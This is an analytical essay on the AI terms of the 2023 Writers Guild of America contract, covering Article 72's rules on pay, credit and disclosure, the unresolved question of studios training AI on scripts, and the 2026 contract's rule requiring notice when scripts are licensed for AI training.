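Keyser helped restart the talks by telephone. On Sunday, September 10, he called Bob Iger, the chief executive of Disney. According to the Los Angeles Times, they spoke for more than an hour and agreed that it was silly to squabble over whose turn it was to make a proposal. Three nights later he called David Zaslav of Warner Bros. Discovery, who stepped out of a party in New York to talk. On September 20, Iger, Zaslav, Donna Langley of NBCUniversal and Ted Sarandos of Netflix met with the Guild's negotiators and presented a new offer.

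The talks nearly collapsed that week over picketing, not AI. According to insiders in TheWrap's *5 Days to End the Strike*, the four executives walked out on Thursday evening over protections for writers who wanted to stay on the picket lines until the actors had a deal. By Saturday the two sides had resolved the main issues and were working on the contract language, which was especially complex for the AI provisions, and the Guild brought in more of its lawyers. It announced the deal on Sunday evening, before the lawyers had finished. The file name at the foot of the contract's pages dates the draft with the Guild's comments to 11:58 p.m. on Monday.

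This fits what Keyser told TheWrap in an interview published on September 29. He said that when the negotiators sat down with executives individually, AI was "easier compared to other stuff". The legal language made it hard, he said, because nobody yet knew AI's full effects on the industry. It probably also helped that the AMPTP had already offered most of the rules on pay and credit in August. Training was the only gap the Guild had named in public.

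### Article 72

The AI terms are in Article 72, a new part of the MBA. The Writers Guild of America (2023) published the full text in its memorandum of agreement with the companies.

In May, the Guild had asked for a rule that AI could not write or rewrite literary material. It got a definition instead, with the companies agreeing that AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", and that its output is not literary material "under this or any prior MBA". But Article 72 does not stop a studio from using AI to write or rewrite a script.

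The Guild did better on source material. In August, the AMPTP had offered to protect the pay, credit and separated rights of writers given unpublished AI text. The contract keeps those protections and illustrates them with two examples. In the first, a company gives Writer A an AI-written screenplay to rewrite. The company must pay A at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a screenwriter who starts with no assigned material. If the company then hires Writer B to rewrite A's version, B gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, and A's script counts when the Guild decides the credits. The second example applies the same rule to television, where a writer who turns an AI story into a script must get at least the minimum for both story and script.

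These rules prevent the cheap rewrites that writers had feared, but they cover only text that nobody has "previously published or exploited". A studio could presumably still buy the rights to a published novel written by AI and treat it as source material. The companies did promise not to publish AI text themselves to get around the rules.

The company must also tell the writer that the text came from AI, a requirement that was not in the Guild's first proposal. Without this disclosure, the pay rule would be of little use, because a writer who mistook a chatbot's draft for a person's would have no reason to ask for the full fee.

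The companies also gained a say in writers' use of AI. The Guild's opening proposal had left writers free to use chatbots, but under Article 72 a writer needs the company's consent and must follow its AI policies. The company can refuse, for example because AI text might weaken its copyright in the script. If it agrees, whatever the writer produces with AI counts as the writer's own literary material. A company cannot make a writer use ChatGPT to write, though it can require software that doesn't generate text, such as a plagiarism checker.

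Finally, each company must meet the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss how it uses and plans to use AI. These meetings are in addition to the rules, whereas in May the companies had offered yearly meetings instead of rules. The meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, so the Guild may not be free to tell its members what it learns.

### How accurate was Keyser's summary?

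Keyser said in TheWrap's *WGA’s Chris Keyser and David Goodman* that the Guild had won "really deep meaningful protections". He said that AI output did not count as literary material, that only a person could get the writing credit, and that the writer's pay "cannot be infringed upon".

The point about credit is right, since software cannot get a writing credit under the MBA. But Article 72 doesn't require a film to have a writer, so it leaves open the case Geisinger had noticed in the spring, of a script that no person worked on.

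The point about pay is too broad. Article 72 protects minimum fees when a company supplies AI text, but a writer who usually earns twice the minimum could still be offered less because a draft already exists. The article also doesn't protect the number of jobs, although a reader commenting on a blog post about the deal thought it meant "you still have to hire the same number of writers", with or without AI. Elsewhere, the contract gave television writers some protection by setting minimum staffing for writers' rooms. Since AI is not a writer, a studio presumably cannot count a chatbot towards that minimum.

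In August, Keyser had said the wording must ensure that AI "does not have the power to replace writers". Article 72 falls short of that because it removes the main savings from replacing part of a writer's job but does not stop a studio from trying to use no writer at all. Mike Schur, the creator of *The Good Place* and a member of the committee, had worried that before the next talks in 2026 the companies might tell writers "we don't need you". *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), which quotes him, concluded that the Guild "appears to have satisfied many of its objectives". That conclusion is fair for pay and credit, but not for the risk Schur described.

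### Who can train AI on a script

The second of Keyser's "two vital things" was training. The law firm McGuireWoods called the Guild "tentatively successful" in getting its AI demands, but the Guild did not get the ban on training. As Fortune reported at the time, the contract does not prohibit studios from training AI on scripts they own.

Keyser explained this by distinguishing the studios, which own the copyright in Guild members' scripts, from technology firms such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which do not. If one of those firms trains a system on the scripts without permission, it may harm the studio as well as the writer. "I think we and the companies are on the same side," he told TheWrap.

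The studios are a harder case because they do own the copyright. Keyser accepted that this gives them "certain" rights to use the scripts with AI, though he thought their extent was unclear. But writers still have rights under the MBA after they sell a script, including residuals and, for some, separated rights. A studio might argue that it can do what it likes with its property, and a writer might answer that training is a new use that the writer never sold. Keyser told August that the balance between the two "is going to have to be worked out".

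The contract does not settle whether scripts may be used to train AI. Each side reserved all its rights on anything Article 72 doesn't address. In the contract's one example, a writer who has kept "reserved rights" in a script, or the Guild on that writer's behalf, may still argue that those rights cover training. Not every writer has such rights, and a court or an arbitrator could reject the argument.

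Keyser said the two sides would negotiate "whenever the time comes" that their rights conflict. This was optimistic, because Article 72 requires the companies to meet with the Guild but not to bargain over training before the contract expires. Until then, a studio could train a system on its whole library, and the Guild's main recourse would be an untested legal claim.

### "A world we don't understand"

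Keyser defended the decision to wait in an interview with The Hollywood Reporter soon after the deal. Rusch (2023) quoted the passage in *Business Musings*. He said that "instead of trying to negotiate beforehand a world we don't understand", the Guild had kept all its rights to negotiate for writers, and that writers had kept all their rights under the law and the MBA to protect themselves if companies used their material for training.

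Kristine Kathryn Rusch, a novelist who had followed the strike closely, thought at first that the Guild had "whiffed" on training, but she changed her mind after reading the full contract. She concluded that the Guild had settled what it understood and left the rest for later because the law on AI was shifting, the old contract had expired and it had to agree to something. She wished more novelists would be as careful with their own contracts.

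There is a good argument for the Guild's decision to reserve its rights on training. The Guild gave up nothing by doing so, whereas a vague clause, or one with a token payment attached, might have given the studios a permission they did not clearly have.

But the argument also resembles the one the studios made in May, when they said AI raised hard questions and needed more discussion. According to Fortune, they had wanted to leave the whole subject until 2026. The Guild was right to refuse to wait on pay and credit, since those rules did not depend on knowing what AI would become. On training, the studios largely got the delay they wanted, though Keyser could fairly reply that the Guild had at least put its claim in writing.

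As Keyser had told August, waiting also lets the AMPTP come to treat a subject as settled. A reservation of rights makes it harder to argue that the subject is settled, but it doesn't give the studios any reason to offer more next time.

### On the same side

The alliance with the studios against AI firms was slow to form. In December 2024, the Guild's leaders wrote to the major studios to demand action against technology companies that were training AI on members' work. "The studios, as copyright holders," they wrote, "have done nothing to stop this theft." The Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024) reported the letter, in which the leaders also accused the studios of letting those companies "plunder entire libraries".

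Keyser had been right that the studios had a legal interest in stopping this, but the Guild needed them to act on it. A studio that owns the copyright in a script generally decides whether to sue for infringement, and it may have reasons not to, such as wanting to do business with the AI company.

Written By, the Guild's magazine, reported that the western branch had also taken part in a European Union consultation on AI models and endorsed a U.S. federal bill that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they had trained on. The same article advised writers to refuse AI transcription of Zoom pitch meetings, because a transcript amounts to leaving written material behind for free.

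Keyser had described outside firms that use scripts without owning them, and studios that own them. A third possibility emerged in the meantime, in which a studio licenses its library to an outside firm. The studio then has an interest in the training going ahead, and the writer may get nothing. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*, published before the 2026 talks, cited Disney's collaboration with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as an example of how much the issue had changed since the strike.

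### The 2026 contract

Keyser did not negotiate the next contract. The Ankler, a Hollywood trade publication, reported that he had stepped aside after the strike. Ellen Stutzman and John August were on the negotiating team, and the Guild entered the talks seeking payment for writers whose work companies used to train AI.

"The good news is those specific protections we won have held up," August said of the 2023 terms before the talks, in remarks quoted by The A.V. Club. He added that the studios were not trying to replace writers with AI or feeding scripts into it to generate replacements. August was not a neutral judge, since he had helped write the protections and was about to ask members to trust the Guild again. But he also had good reason to say so if the studios were doing this, because it would have strengthened the case for payment.

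The Guild did not get the payment. According to WGA West's *Know Your Rights*, the 2026 contract keeps all the 2023 protections and adds a rule on licensing. A company must notify the Guild in writing if it licenses scripts, or the films and series made from them, to an AI developer to train a commercial system. The notice must include "any remuneration for writers", so the company has to report any payment but is not required to make one.

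According to the Guild's summary, the rule does not cover a studio that trains its own system on its own scripts. Keyser had found this case the hardest in 2023, and it remains unresolved.

Quartz (2026) wrote that the deal made AI "an afterthought rather than a centerpiece", and pointed out that the studios had not agreed to pay for training. The Ankler's *The WGA’s Surprise Deal* noted its "limited movement on AI". The Guild's leaders defended the contract mostly on other grounds. It put $321 million into the health plan but raised deductibles and premiums. Michele Mulroney, by then president of the western branch, said in WTOP's *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026) that writers had secured it "in the face of industry contraction and runaway health care cost inflation". Members approved it with 90% of the vote.

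Mulroney's defence also shows how waiting may have hurt the Guild. In September 2023 the actors were on strike too, and Warner Bros. Discovery expected the strikes to cut its earnings for the year by $300 million to $500 million. In 2026 the Guild understood AI better, but it had less power to make the studios pay for using it. It had a health fund to rescue, and film and television production employment in Los Angeles was 30% below its late-2022 peak.

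Writers might well have won nothing more by holding out in 2023. The studios had conceded nearly everything else about AI but still refused to limit training, and a longer strike would have cost writers more income for a rule that neither side knew how to write. Keyser's choice was reasonable given what he knew. But he had expected the Guild to negotiate when the conflict over training arrived, and its first attempt produced only a duty to notify. The new contract runs for four years instead of the usual three, so the Guild's next regular chance to ask for payment is in 2030.
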